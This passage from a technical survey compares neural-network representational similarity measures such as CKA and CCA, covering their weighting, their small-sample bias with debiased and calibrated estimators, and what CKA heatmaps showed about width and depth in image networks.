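The argument also has a gap. The next layer can undo A, but the current layer would first have to produce XA, and a ReLU layer can't produce arbitrary mixtures of its neurons' outputs. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) proves that, if two conditions hold, a layer's neurons in one network are reordered and rescaled copies of those in the other, so the two can't differ by a general linear map. The conditions are that the inputs to the nonlinear function in the two networks match up to an affine map at that layer and the next, and that the nonlinearity of every neuron in that layer affects the next layer. Li and colleagues found many neurons with no close counterpart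 in another network, so ordinary networks may not meet these conditions.

Rescaling single neurons remains a problem for CKA. In a layer of 100 uncorrelated neurons with equal variance, multiplying one neuron's activations by a very large number lowers linear CKA between the original and altered layers to about 0.1, although the next layer can undo the change by shrinking its weights on that neuron. With N neurons, CKA falls to about 1/√N, which approaches zero as the layer gets wider, while CCA is 1 at any width.

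Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, seem to give the clearest account of how CKA and CCA differ. They assign a random target number to each input and find the weighted sum of neurons in each layer that best reproduces the targets, subject to a penalty. They then compare the two layers' predictions and average over many random targets. If the penalty is on large weights, the normalized average is linear CKA. If the penalty is only on large outputs and the layers have equal width, the result is the mean squared canonical correlation. Reading out a low-variance direction takes large weights, so such directions count for little in CKA, whereas CCA counts all directions equally. CCA is therefore better for asking what a later layer could compute given any weights, and CKA for asking what it could compute easily,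 without large weights.

### CCA and its relatives

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the neurons in X and a weighted sum of the neurons in Y that correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. It then finds the next most correlated pair of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones from its own layer, and continues until there is one pair for each neuron in the smaller layer. If that layer has p₁ neurons, this gives p₁ correlations, ρ₁ to ρₚ₁, each between 0 and 1. Researchers summarize them by their mean or the mean of their squares.

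In practice, one replaces the columns of each centered matrix with an orthonormal basis: columns of length 1, at right angles to each other, that span the same space. Calling these bases Q_X and Q_Y, the canonical correlations are the singular values of Q_YᵀQ_X, and

mean squared CCA = ‖Q_YᵀQ_X‖² / p₁

This differs from linear CKA between the two bases only by a factor of √(p₂/p₁), where p₁ and p₂ are the numbers of neurons in the smaller and larger layers.

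CCA gives every direction equal weight, including directions that contain only noise. Raghu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a 50-dimensional layer A and two 200-dimensional layers, B and C. Both B and C contain the 50 dimensions of A. The other 150 dimensions are noise in B but useful features in C. CCA gives A the same similarity to both, although A contains everything useful in B and only part of what is useful in C.

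In SVCCA, Raghu and colleagues first reduce each layer to the principal components that together explain 99 percent of its variance, then run CCA on those components and average the correlations. Scale therefore affects which components are kept, but not how much each kept component counts. SVCCA is invariant to an invertible linear map only if the map doesn't change which directions are kept.

In **projection-weighted CCA**, Morcos and colleagues keep all the correlations but take a weighted average instead of a plain one. Let hᵢ be the i-th weighted sum of neurons that CCA finds in the first of the two layers being compared, with one value per input, rescaled to length 1. The weight of the i-th correlation is the sum of the absolute dot products between hᵢ and each neuron's activations, so a direction counts for more if it accounts for more of the layer's activity.

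Morcos and colleagues based the weighting on how networks changed during training. Many canonical correlations between a layer and its final state kept changing long after performance had stopped improving. The 100 directions that settled earliest stayed stable, while the 100 least settled soon lost their correlation with later versions of the layer. They interpret the unstable directions as noise. In a simulation with 200 neurons per network, they varied how many dimensions carried a shared signal and how many carried noise. As the share of noise grew, plain CCA increasingly underestimated the shared structure, SVCCA did somewhat better, and the weighted version's estimate stayed nearly constant.

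The weights come from only one of the two layers, so swapping the layers can change the score. They also depend on individual neurons, so the score isn't strictly invariant to rotation.

**Linear regression.** Another option is to predict every neuron in X from all the neurons in Y and report the fraction of the variance in X that the predictions explain:

R² = ‖Q_YᵀX‖² / ‖X‖²

The R² from linearly predicting layer X from layer Y is unchanged by any invertible linear map of Y, but it depends on the scale of directions in X. Kornblith and colleagues show that projection-weighted CCA becomes this R² if one squares both the correlations and the dot products in the weights.

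The four-input example shows how these scores differ. X has two neurons: the first is an exact copy of Y, and the second is unrelated to Y. The columns show each score for the original activations and after multiplying the second neuron by 3 or by 100.

| Score | Original | × 3 | × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SVCCA, 99 percent of variance | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 1 | 1 | 1 |
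| Regression, Y predicted from X | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Regression, X predicted from Y | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Linear CKA | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.0001 |

SVCCA falls from 1 to 0 because the second neuron eventually accounts for more than 99 percent of the variance, so the method discards the copy of Y. Projection weighting makes no difference here, since there is only one correlation to average.

### CKA as variance-weighted CCA

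CCA and linear CKA turn out to be sums over the same quantities with different weights. Write uᵢ for the inputs' positions along the i-th principal component of X, rescaled to a vector of length 1, and vⱼ for the same thing in Y. These are the left singular vectors of the two centered activation matrices. Let λᵢ and μⱼ be the corresponding squared singular values, which are proportional to the variance that each component explains. Then, with both layers at full column rank,

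mean squared CCA = Σᵢⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / p₁

linear CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√(Σᵢλᵢ²) × √(Σⱼμⱼ²))

The squared dot product ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² is 1 if the two components arrange the inputs identically, up to scale and sign, and 0 if they are uncorrelated. CCA sums these overlaps over every pair of components. CKA multiplies each overlap by the variances of both components before summing, as Kornblith and colleagues showed and *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) notes. Regression weights each overlap by the variance in the predicted layer only.

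In the four-input example, one component of X has an overlap of 1 with Y's only component, and the other has an overlap of 0. The variances λ₁, λ₂ and μ₁ are all 2. CCA is 1/1 = 1, and CKA is (2 × 2 × 1)/(√8 × 2) = 0.71. Tripling the second neuron raises λ₂ to 18 but does not change the overlaps. CCA stays at 1, while the larger denominator lowers CKA to 0.11.

The original gap between 1 and 0.71 arises because CCA divides by the number of dimensions in the smaller layer, so it doesn't penalize X for containing something missing from Y. Unequal variances don't contribute to this gap, since X's two components start with equal variance. The further drop to 0.11 comes entirely from the variance weighting.

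CKA weights each pair of components by the product of their variances, so high-variance components count much more than low-variance ones. Suppose each of two layers has one component with variance 10 and one with variance 1. If the layers share only the large component, CKA is 100/101, or about 0.99. If they share only the small one, CKA is 1/101, or about 0.01. Mean squared CCA is 0.5 in both cases.

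Whether this weighting is an advantage depends on whether the high-variance directions carry the important information. Kornblith and colleagues found that two CIFAR-10 networks trained from different random initializations mainly shared the directions with the largest variance. In the 64-neuron layer just before the output, the networks shared about ten dimensions, the same as the number of image classes.

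The components with the most variance are not always the most useful, however. Csiszárik and colleagues joined networks through maps limited to 4, 8 or 16 dimensions, and maps trained on the task gave better accuracy than maps chosen to reproduce as much of the variance as possible.

Adding a penalty on large weights to CCA gives a family of scores between CCA and linear CKA. With suitable normalization, the score equals CCA when the penalty is zero and approaches linear CKA as the penalty grows. Kornblith and colleagues considered these scores less practical for exploring networks because the user would have to choose the penalty.

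### The layer-matching test

Kornblith and colleagues compared these scores using the layer-matching test mentioned earlier. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional image network on CIFAR-10 from different random starts, and the copies averaged 89.4 percent accuracy. For each layer in one copy, they found the most similar layer in another copy and counted the match as correct if it was at the same position. They left out the output layer, so guessing among the remaining nine would be right about 11 percent of the time.

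They repeated the test with ten copies of a Transformer encoder for English-to-German translation. Each encoder has 12 sublayers, so guessing would be right about 8 percent of the time. The table gives the range over four places to record activations within a sublayer.

| Score | Image network, % correct | Transformer, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 | 85.3–94.9 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 | 87.8–95.3 |
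| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 | 75.9–89.5 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 | 84.7–90.8 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1 | 87.0–96.1 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9–83.7 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6–95.6 |

On the image network, CKA was almost perfect, while every version of CCA was close to chance or worse. Changing SVCCA's 99 percent threshold didn't help. On the Transformer, every score did far better than chance, but linear CKA no longer led, and mean squared CCA beat it at three of the four places.

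Differences in layer width may explain much of this contrast. The image network's first layer applies 16 filters at 32 × 32 positions, which makes 16,384 neurons if each position of each filter counts as one. The last layer before the output has 64. With 50,000 inputs, mean squared CCA between the first layer and an unrelated, smaller layer would be around 0.33 by chance. If the 64-neuron layer were the wider of the two, it would be about 0.001. Wide layers would therefore tend to score as the best match whatever they contained, which could also explain how one version did worse than guessing. All the Transformer's layers have the same width, so none has this advantage. If so, the image-network result is strong evidence against using CCA on layers of very different widths, but weaker evidence for variance weighting itself.

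The Transformer showed one difference that CCA can't detect. Each sublayer rescales its features before its main operation. CKA computed after this rescaling showed an alternating pattern between attention and feed-forward sublayers that was consistent across networks. CCA values were identical before and after the rescaling.

Balogh and Jelasity repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with ten residual networks and ten small vision Transformers. Linear CKA was right 96 percent of the time on the residual networks and 35 percent on the vision Transformers. Projection-weighted CCA scored 12.5 and 8.3 percent, the same as guessing among 8 and 12 layers. CKA therefore beat projection-weighted CCA on both architectures, but it was nearly perfect only on the residual networks. An affine map fitted between the two layers' activations also did well on the residual networks, at 92.5 percent, even though invertible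 linear maps of the source layer don't affect how well such a map fits.

Klabunde and colleagues list several other studies that use this kind of test. The test assumes that layers at the same position in two networks have the same function, which is plausible but not guaranteed. If several neighboring layers do nearly the same thing, a wrong match may not reflect a flaw in the score. The test also depends only on which layer ranks first. A score that gave 0.90 to the right layer and 0.89 to all the others would pass perfectly, so a good result doesn't show that a CKA of 0.9 means the same thing in two experiments.

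A score can also match layers well and still fail to detect a serious loss of information. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) examined this with BERT, a Transformer language model, first comparing pairs of models trained from different random starts. According to projection-weighted CCA, the seventh layers of two models were further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer in its own model. CKA did better, distinguishing the other model's seventh layer from layers 4 and 10 of the same model.

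They then deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, and measured how accurately a simple classifier could still tell positive from negative movie reviews using what remained. CKA between the original and the reduced layer stayed higher than CKA between two differently initialized models until 97 percent of the components were gone. By then the classifier's accuracy had fallen from 80 to 63 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Projection-weighted CCA fell below its own between-model value after about 55 percent of the components were gone, when accuracy was still 75 percent. CKA's variance weighting makes it less sensitive to differences between training runs, but also to the loss of small components, even when they contain information that the classifier needs.

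## Estimating CKA from a limited number of inputs

Researchers usually want to know how similar two layers are across all inputs of some kind, such as natural photos, but they have to estimate this by computing CKA on a sample. The ordinary formula overestimates similarity when the sample is small. Even unrelated layers get a positive score, which tends to rise as the layers get wider relative to the number of inputs.

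### Where the excess comes from

The excess comes from linear CKA's numerator, which sums the squared covariances between neurons in the two layers. If the layers are unrelated, the true covariances are all zero, but their estimates from a finite sample are slightly positive or negative. Squaring makes these errors positive, so they add up instead of canceling.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) derives the CKA score expected by chance for two unrelated layers with p₁ and p₂ neurons, assuming the neurons are uncorrelated and have variance 1. With n inputs, the squared covariance between a neuron in one layer and a neuron in the other averages 1/(n − 1), so the p₁p₂ pairs add p₁p₂/(n − 1) to the numerator. When there are many more inputs than neurons, the denominator is close to √(p₁p₂), so the chance score is about √(p₁p₂)/(n − 1). Two unrelated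 layers of 100 neurons each would score about 0.1 on 1,001 inputs.

*Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) traces the same problem to the diagonals of the Gram matrices. Each diagonal entry compares an input with itself, so it tends to be large and positive in both matrices, whatever the layers represent. The true HSIC is an average over pairs of independent inputs, so an estimate of it should exclude these n self-comparisons.

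When neurons far outnumber inputs, the self-comparisons dominate CKA. Independent random vectors with very many entries are nearly orthogonal, so both Gram matrices are close to a multiple of the identity matrix, and CKA is close to 1. Gröger and colleagues prove that this happens even when the layers are partly related. If two layers share some of their random activations, their true CKA can be, say, 0.25, but the CKA measured on any fixed number of inputs still approaches 1 as the layers get wider.

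### The chance baseline

The chance baseline is the average score when the inputs of one layer are randomly re-paired with those of the other. For CKA it has an exact formula, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, credit to earlier work on the RV coefficient. With K̄ and L̄ as the centered Gram matrices,

chance baseline = √(PR(K̄) × PR(L̄)) / (n − 1)

PR is the participation ratio, an effective number of dimensions:

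PR(K̄) = (tr K̄)² / ‖K̄‖² = (Σᵢλᵢ)² / Σᵢλᵢ²

The λᵢ are proportional to the variances of the principal components, as before. If ten components have equal variance and the rest have none, the participation ratio is 10. If two components have variances 10 and 1, it is 121/101, or about 1.2, because the first component has most of the variance.

The formula comes from averaging CKA over every possible re-pairing. Re-pairing reorders the rows and columns of L̄ but doesn't change its norm, so CKA's denominator stays the same. Averaging L̄ over every order gives a matrix with one value along the diagonal and another everywhere else. Because each row of L̄ sums to zero, this average must be a multiple of the centering matrix H, and comparing traces shows that the multiple is tr(L̄)/(n − 1). The inner product of the averaged matrix with K̄ is then tr(K̄)tr(L̄)/(n − 1), and dividing by the norms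 of K̄ and L̄ gives the baseline.

In the four-input example, the participation ratios are 2 for X and 1 for Y, so the baseline is √2/3, or about 0.47. Of the 24 ways to pair the inputs, 8 give a CKA of 0.71 and 16 give 0.35, which also average 0.47. A third of random pairings therefore produce the 0.71 that looked like substantial similarity.

The CKA expected by chance falls quickly as the number of inputs grows. For two layers that each have a participation ratio of 200, it is about 0.20 with 1,025 inputs (200/1,024) and 0.02 with 10,001.

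The formula doesn't include the number of neurons. A layer with 4,000 neurons and a single dominant component has a participation ratio near 1. Width still matters because wider layers often spread their variance over more components. Gröger and colleagues checked this on pretrained vision Transformers of different widths, using the same 1,024 images for each. They calculated the score that a pair of networks had to exceed to stand out from random re-pairings, and found that it correlated at 0.88 with the pair's combined width.

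For matrices of independent random numbers, the participation ratio is about np/(n + p), where p is the number of columns. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) compares a random matrix of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with others of 10 to 250,000 columns. The expected CKA is about 0.07 at 10 columns, 0.5 at 1,024 and 0.71 at 250,000. It levels off near 0.71 because the first matrix stays at 1,024 columns. If both matrices kept gaining columns, the score would approach 1.

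### Leaving out the self-comparisons

The true HSIC combines three averages over independent inputs a, b, c and d, with k and l as the kernels of the two layers:

HSIC = E[k(a, b) l(a, b)] − 2E[k(a, b) l(a, c)] + E[k(a, b)] E[l(c, d)]

The last two terms do the centering. The ordinary estimator lets a, b, c and d be the same input, which causes the bias. In *Feature Selection via Dependence Maximization* (2012), Song, Smola and colleagues removed it by averaging only over distinct inputs. Their estimator doesn't need to list every combination:

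1. Compute both Gram matrices without centering, and set their diagonals to zero. Call the results K̃ and L̃.
2. Multiply the matching entries of K̃ and L̃ and add up the products. Call the total A.
3. Multiply the sum of all entries in K̃ by the sum of all entries in L̃, and divide by (n − 1)(n − 2). Call this B.
4. For each input, multiply its row sum in K̃ by its row sum in L̃. Add up these products and multiply by 2/(n − 2). Call this C.
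5. The unbiased estimate is HSIC₁ = (A + B − C) / (n(n − 3)), which requires at least four inputs.

Debiased CKA is the usual CKA formula with HSIC₁ in place of all three HSIC terms. It ranges from −1 to 1, and its average over random re-pairings is exactly zero. Shi and colleagues also give its mean square over these re-pairings as 2/(n(n − 3)), so with 1,025 inputs, unrelated layers of any width typically score within about 0.001 of zero.

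For the four-input example, A is 2, B is 1.33 and C is 2, so HSIC₁ is 0.33. The same steps give 0.67 for X with itself and 0.17 for Y with itself, so debiased CKA is 1. That is higher than the ordinary score of 0.71, even though the two layers treat inputs 3 and 4 differently. Across the 24 pairings, debiased CKA is 1 for 8 and −0.5 for 16, so the average is zero, as expected. The correction removes the average error under re-pairing but not the noise, which is very large with only four inputs.

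Debiased CKA isn't quite unbiased either. HSIC₁ is right on average, but a ratio of such estimates generally is not. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. They study a related measure that does have one, the squared distance between the two centered kernels:

CKD² = HSIC(K, K) + HSIC(L, L) − 2 HSIC(K, L)

This distance lacks CKA's normalization, so it changes when one layer's activations are rescaled, which makes it awkward for comparing layers of different networks. Xiong and colleagues sample both inputs and neurons at random, and bound the variance of their estimate by a constant times CKD² × ε + ε², where ε = 1/n + 1/p₁ + 1/p₂. The rate doesn't depend on how many dimensions the inputs have, so high-dimensional inputs such as photos don't inherently need an extremely large sample.

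### Computing CKA in batches

The simplest remedy for a small sample is a larger one, but the activations of a wide, deep network on a whole test set may not fit in memory. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, avoid this by processing the inputs in small batches. For each batch i they compute the Gram matrices Kᵢ and Lᵢ and the three HSIC₁ values. They average each value over all batches, and only then normalize:

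minibatch CKA = mean HSIC₁(Kᵢ, Lᵢ) / √(mean HSIC₁(Kᵢ, Kᵢ) × mean HSIC₁(Lᵢ, Lᵢ))

Nguyen and colleagues went through the test set ten times, dividing it into new random batches of 256 inputs on each pass. Their heatmaps show the resulting scores for every pair of layers in a network.

Estimating CKA from batches requires the unbiased estimator. Two unrelated layers with participation ratios of 100 would have an ordinary CKA of about 0.39 on a batch of 256 inputs. More batches would reduce the noise around 0.39 but would not bring the score closer to zero.

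The order of averaging and dividing also matters. In a small batch, all three HSIC₁ values are noisy, and a denominator that happens to be small can make the ratio far too large. Averaging the ratios from many batches keeps the resulting bias, whereas averaging the HSIC₁ values before dividing makes the denominator stable. Chun and colleagues show that with N independent samples and unbiased HSIC estimates, the remaining bias of the ratio shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

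Nguyen and colleagues prove that the batch average of HSIC₁ converges to the value for the full dataset as the number of passes grows. HSIC₁ is an average over all sets of four distinct inputs. With random batches, every such set has the same probability of landing together in one batch, so the expected batch average equals the full-dataset value, and the law of large numbers does the rest. (The proof assumes that the batches divide the dataset evenly.)

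The estimate converges to the score on that test set, so extra passes can't make up for a test set that is too small. The proof also doesn't establish that ten passes are enough. On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, ten passes put only about 23 percent of image pairs in the same batch at least once. That is still more than 11 million pairs, which is probably plenty for a stable average.

### Brain recordings and missing neurons

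Biased estimates are a particular problem in neuroscience, where recordings are expensive and researchers often have more measurements per stimulus than stimuli. Murphy and colleagues compared two image networks, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, with brain recordings of people viewing the same images. They used functional MRI from three people viewing 720 images and magnetic recordings (MEG) from three people viewing 1,854 images. The MRI scans of V1, the first visual area of the cortex, had between 839 and 1,104 measurement points per person. As controls, they shuffled the brain responses among the images or replaced them with random numbers.

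Ordinary CKA was high even for the random numbers. With real MRI responses it was only slightly higher than with shuffled ones, and with MEG the two scores were equal. Debiased CKA was zero for both the random numbers and the shuffled responses. It was slightly positive for correctly ordered MRI data but showed no match for MEG. Unlike ordinary CKA, it also recovered a pattern known from earlier work, in which early visual areas match early network layers and later areas match later ones. Murphy and colleagues caution that different preprocessing might reveal a match in the MEG data as well.

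They suggest that ordinary CKA responds partly to a general structure that all brain responses share, but the chance baseline is a simpler explanation. Shuffling leaves the participation ratios unchanged, so shuffled data should on average score exactly at the baseline. Random numbers should score even higher because their participation ratio is higher than that of brain responses with correlated measurement points.

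Debiasing for inputs leaves another error, which Chun and colleagues analyze. An electrode array records only a small fraction of the neurons in a brain area. HSIC(K, K) compares every recorded neuron with every other, including itself, and the self-comparisons make the denominator too large. If the neurons have equal variance, the average debiased CKA is approximately

true CKA / √((1 + (γ₁ − 1)/p₁)(1 + (γ₂ − 1)/p₂))

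where γ₁ and γ₂ are the participation ratios of the complete populations, and p₁ and p₂ are now the numbers of recorded neurons. In one of their simulations, both populations have 300 equally important dimensions and a true CKA of 1. With 200 neurons from each, debiased CKA should be about 0.40. Their own estimator also leaves out the terms in which a neuron meets itself, and it stayed close to 1.

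They then applied it to recordings from two monkeys, each with about 1,000 electrodes over the visual areas V1, V4 and IT. When they compared two separate sets of electrodes in the same area of the same animal, the correct value was 1 on average. Both ordinary and debiased CKA fell well short, by an amount that depended on the number of electrodes, while the new estimator came close even with few electrodes. Between the two animals, the new estimator gave about 0.6 for V1, 0.45 for V4 and 0.3 for IT. This changes how to interpret comparisons with image networks, which match IT less well than V1 by a factor similar to the one between the two monkeys.

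Murphy and colleagues took the zero scores for random matrices as evidence that debiased CKA no longer depends on the number of features. Chun and colleagues object that this holds only when the true similarity is zero, because multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero.

This usually doesn't affect comparisons between artificial networks, because researchers can record every neuron in a layer. It would matter if they recorded only some neurons, or treated a layer as a sample from an imaginary, infinitely wide one. Gröger and colleagues tested Chun and colleagues' estimator on synthetic layers with a shared signal plus independent noise in each neuron. The estimator stayed near its maximum, far above debiased CKA, probably because the noise would average out over infinitely many neurons. This makes it a poor choice for measuring how similar two finite layers are.

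### Calibrating a score by re-pairing

Many similarity measures have no debiased version. Gröger and colleagues propose a procedure that works for any of them, because it measures the chance scores instead of deriving them. For a measure whose maximum is 1, it goes as follows:

1. Compute the observed score s.
2. Randomly reorder the rows of one activation matrix, so that each input is paired with a random other one, and compute the score again. Repeat this R times.
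3. Put the observed score and the R chance scores in one list, sorted from low to high. For a significance level α, the threshold τ is the entry at position (1 − α)(R + 1), rounded up. With R = 200 and α = 0.05, this is the 191st of 201 scores.
4. Count the chance scores that are at least as high as s, add 1, and divide by R + 1. This is the p-value.
5. The calibrated score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

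A raw CKA of 0.40 becomes 0.25 if the threshold is 0.20, and 0.39 if the threshold is 0.02. A perfect score stays at 1. Adding 1 in the fourth step keeps the p-value above zero, and with 200 re-pairings the smallest possible p-value is about 0.005.

If the layers are unrelated, the calibrated score is positive with probability at most α. This guarantee requires exchangeable inputs, meaning that every pairing would be equally likely if the layers were unrelated. Tokens from the same sentence or frames from the same video would violate this requirement. For such data, Gröger and colleagues recommend reordering inputs only within groups, or moving whole groups together.

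The procedure takes little compute for CKA because each re-pairing only reorders an existing Gram matrix. With 200 re-pairings, it took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on an older graphics card. The threshold stabilized after about 50 re-pairings, but the calibrated scores took 100 to 200, so Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200.

They tested the procedure on unrelated random matrices with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 dimensions, using both Gaussian and heavy-tailed noise. Raw CKA rose with the ratio of dimensions to inputs, while the calibrated score stayed at zero. The false positive rate stayed at or below 5 percent. When they added a shared signal, the detection rate rose quickly with the signal's strength. In another test, they added increasing noise to a fixed signal. Raw scores remained between about 0.4 and 0.6 even when the signal was no longer detectable, but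 calibrated scores fell to nearly zero.

For CKA itself, calibrated scores closely matched debiased ones. Debiased CKA seems the better default where it is available, because it doesn't require choosing α and corrects each HSIC term directly. Re-pairing is still useful for computing the p-value, but it can't correct the error from unrecorded neurons, because that error lowers the measured similarity and leaves the chance level at zero.

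### Taking the best of many layer pairs

Researchers often don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare all of them and report the highest score. Two models with 24 layers each have 576 layer pairs. If the models were unrelated and each pair had a 5 percent chance of passing its threshold, about 29 pairs would pass by chance on average, and the reported score would come from one of them.

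Gröger and colleagues show that if chance scores have mean μ and vary on a scale σ, the expected maximum over M layer pairs is at most μ plus a constant times σ√(ln M). Going from 2 to 128 layers per model raises M from 4 to 16,384 and the bound on the excess over μ by a factor of about 2.6. The real increase is smaller because neighboring layers tend to have similar scores, but comparing deeper models still gives more chances for a high score.

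To correct for this, one draws a single random order of the inputs, applies it to every layer of the second model, recomputes the scores for all layer pairs and records the highest. Repeating this gives a distribution of the maxima expected by chance, and the observed maximum replaces s in the procedure above. Using the same order for every layer preserves the similarities between a model's own layers, so each chance maximum comes from a search just like the original one. Statisticians call this the maxT procedure.

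In a test with unrelated random layers that had eight times as many dimensions as inputs, the highest raw CKA rose as the models went from 2 to 128 layers. Calibrating the maximum itself kept it stable, but calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum did not solve the problem.

Shi and colleagues found that calibrating the maximum score across layer pairs has a drawback when the score is ordinary CKA. The threshold is set by the pair with the largest chance baseline, which may not be the pair with the best score. Suppose the best pair scores 0.40 with a baseline of 0.05, and another pair has a baseline of 0.30. The threshold will be around 0.30, so the best pair's calibrated score will be about 0.14 instead of 0.37. Calibration can therefore hide a real trend in a family of models whose participation ratios grow with size. When Shi and colleagues compared three sizes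 of the language model LLaMA-1 with vision models, calibration changed the average rank correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. Three sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the reversal is a reason for caution about Gröger and colleagues' finding that calibration removes most of the apparent convergence in CKA between vision and language models. Debiased CKA has a baseline of zero for every layer pair, so it avoids this problem.

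### What to report with a score

A CKA of 0.40 is hard to interpret without the number of inputs and the estimator. Murphy and colleagues point to several brain studies that used CKA without specifying the debiased version. For ordinary CKA, readers also need the two participation ratios, which give the chance baseline and take very little computation. If the score is the best of several layer pairs, readers need the number of pairs searched and the maximum score under re-pairing. For brain data, they also need the number of recorded neurons or electrodes.

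A p-value doesn't measure how precise the score is. With thousands of inputs, even a debiased CKA of 0.01 can be clearly above chance. An error bar requires a different kind of resampling, the bootstrap, which draws inputs with replacement, keeps each input's two representations paired, and recomputes the score many times. Xiong and colleagues recommend bootstrapping both inputs and neurons for their distance, except when the distance is close to zero. Debiased CKA requires some care because drawing with replacement puts some inputs into the sample more than once, and comparing the copies brings back the self-comparisons that the estimator was designed to leave out.

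## What CKA showed about width and depth in vision networks

Wider and deeper image networks are usually more accurate, but accuracy can't show whether the added neurons and layers change how a network represents its inputs. Kornblith et al. and later Nguyen et al. studied this by computing CKA for every pair of layers and plotting the scores as a heatmap.

### How to read a CKA heatmap

A CKA heatmap is a square grid with a network's layers along both sides, in order from input to output. Each cell's color shows the CKA between the layer in its row and the layer in its column, and brighter means higher. The diagonal compares each layer with itself, so it is always 1, and the grid is symmetric about it. The area near the diagonal is usually bright because neighboring layers tend to be similar. A large bright square on the diagonal is a run of layers that are all similar to each other. If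 the two sides of the grid represent different networks, the brightest cells show which layers correspond.

Many image networks are residual networks, or ResNets. Their layers form small groups, called residual units here, and the network adds each unit's input to its output. This addition, called a residual connection or skip connection, produces a checkerboard pattern in the heatmap.

A toy network with one neuron per layer shows why. The input has variance 1, and two residual units each add a new signal with variance 0.25 that is uncorrelated with everything before it. With one neuron per layer, linear CKA is the squared correlation:

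| | Input | Unit 1 | Sum 1 | Unit 2 | Sum 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Unit 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Sum 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Unit 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Sum 2 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 1 |

The input and the two sums score at least 0.67 with each other, because each sum contains everything before it. A unit's own output scores at most 0.20 with any other layer. High and low scores therefore alternate along each sum's row.

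Kornblith and colleagues found this pattern in a 62-layer ResNet and removed it by plotting the sums separately from the layers inside the units. A ResNet processes an image in stages, each at a lower resolution than the last, and the separate plots showed that layers in the same stage were more similar than layers in different stages.

### Early findings on depth, width and datasets

To study depth, Kornblith and colleagues took a ten-layer network without residual connections and repeated its layers two, four or eight times. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 93.9 percent with 10 layers, 94.8 with 18, 93.7 with 34 and 91.3 with 66. In the deepest network, more than half of the layers had representations very similar to the last layer's.

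This suggested that the later layers contributed little, and the team checked it with linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts the image's class from one layer's activations, while the network stays fixed. In the shallower networks, probe accuracy rose from layer to layer. In the 66-layer network, it stopped rising less than halfway through. The probes don't rely on CKA, so they are good evidence that the extra depth was wasted. ResNets did not show this problem.

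For width, the team found that CKA between networks trained from different random starts approached 1 as their layers got wider. Early layers reached high similarity at smaller widths than later ones. Ordinary CKA's upward bias for wide layers is unlikely to explain the result, because on 10,000 test images, unrelated layers would need participation ratios near 10,000 to score close to 1 by chance.

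Early layers also had similar representations in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of 10. Untrained networks were much less similar to either group, so training produced most of the similarity. However, both datasets consist of small photos collected by the same procedure, so the result provides little evidence about networks trained on very different images.

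### Block structure

Nguyen and colleagues trained ResNets on CIFAR-10, with 14 to 164 layers and up to ten times the standard number of filters per layer. They trained ten copies of each from different random starts. The smallest networks showed only the checkerboard. As the networks got deeper or wider, a large bright square appeared, usually in the last two of the three stages. The square is a long run of consecutive layers with very high CKA to one another, which Nguyen and colleagues call the block structure. Its size and position varied between training runs, but it appeared in every run they plotted of a deep network and a wide one.

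Residual connections don't cause block structure, since it also appeared in wide networks without them. Network size relative to the training data seems to matter more. When Nguyen and colleagues trained on fewer images, narrower and shallower networks developed blocks too. They always computed CKA on the full test set, so the change had to come from the networks. On CIFAR-100, blocks appeared only at greater depths than on CIFAR-10, and the team trained networks of up to 224 layers to study them. The two datasets have the same number of training images, so task difficulty may also matter.

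Block structure closely resembles the pattern in Kornblith and colleagues' 66-layer network, but it appeared without a loss of accuracy. The ResNets reached 94.2 percent accuracy with 56 layers and 94.4 percent with 164. At 38 layers, widening the network tenfold raised accuracy from 93.8 to 95.7 percent.

### One dominant principal component

The cause becomes visible when linear CKA is written as a sum over pairs of principal components, each pair weighted by the product of its variances. If the first component has nearly all the variance in both layers, the other terms are negligible, and

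linear CKA ≈ λ₁μ₁⟨u₁, v₁⟩² / (λ₁μ₁) = ⟨u₁, v₁⟩²

As before, λ and μ are the components' variances, and u and v are the inputs' positions along them. CKA is then the squared cosine between the two representations' first components.

Two layers could thus have a CKA near 1 while sharing only one component, or a CKA near 0 while sharing every component except the first.

In the networks Nguyen and colleagues studied, the first principal component explained a large share of the variance inside a block. A heatmap of the squared cosines between layers' first components looked like the CKA heatmap, and removing the first component from every layer nearly erased the block. In networks without block structure, the first component explained much less of the variance, and removing it changed little.

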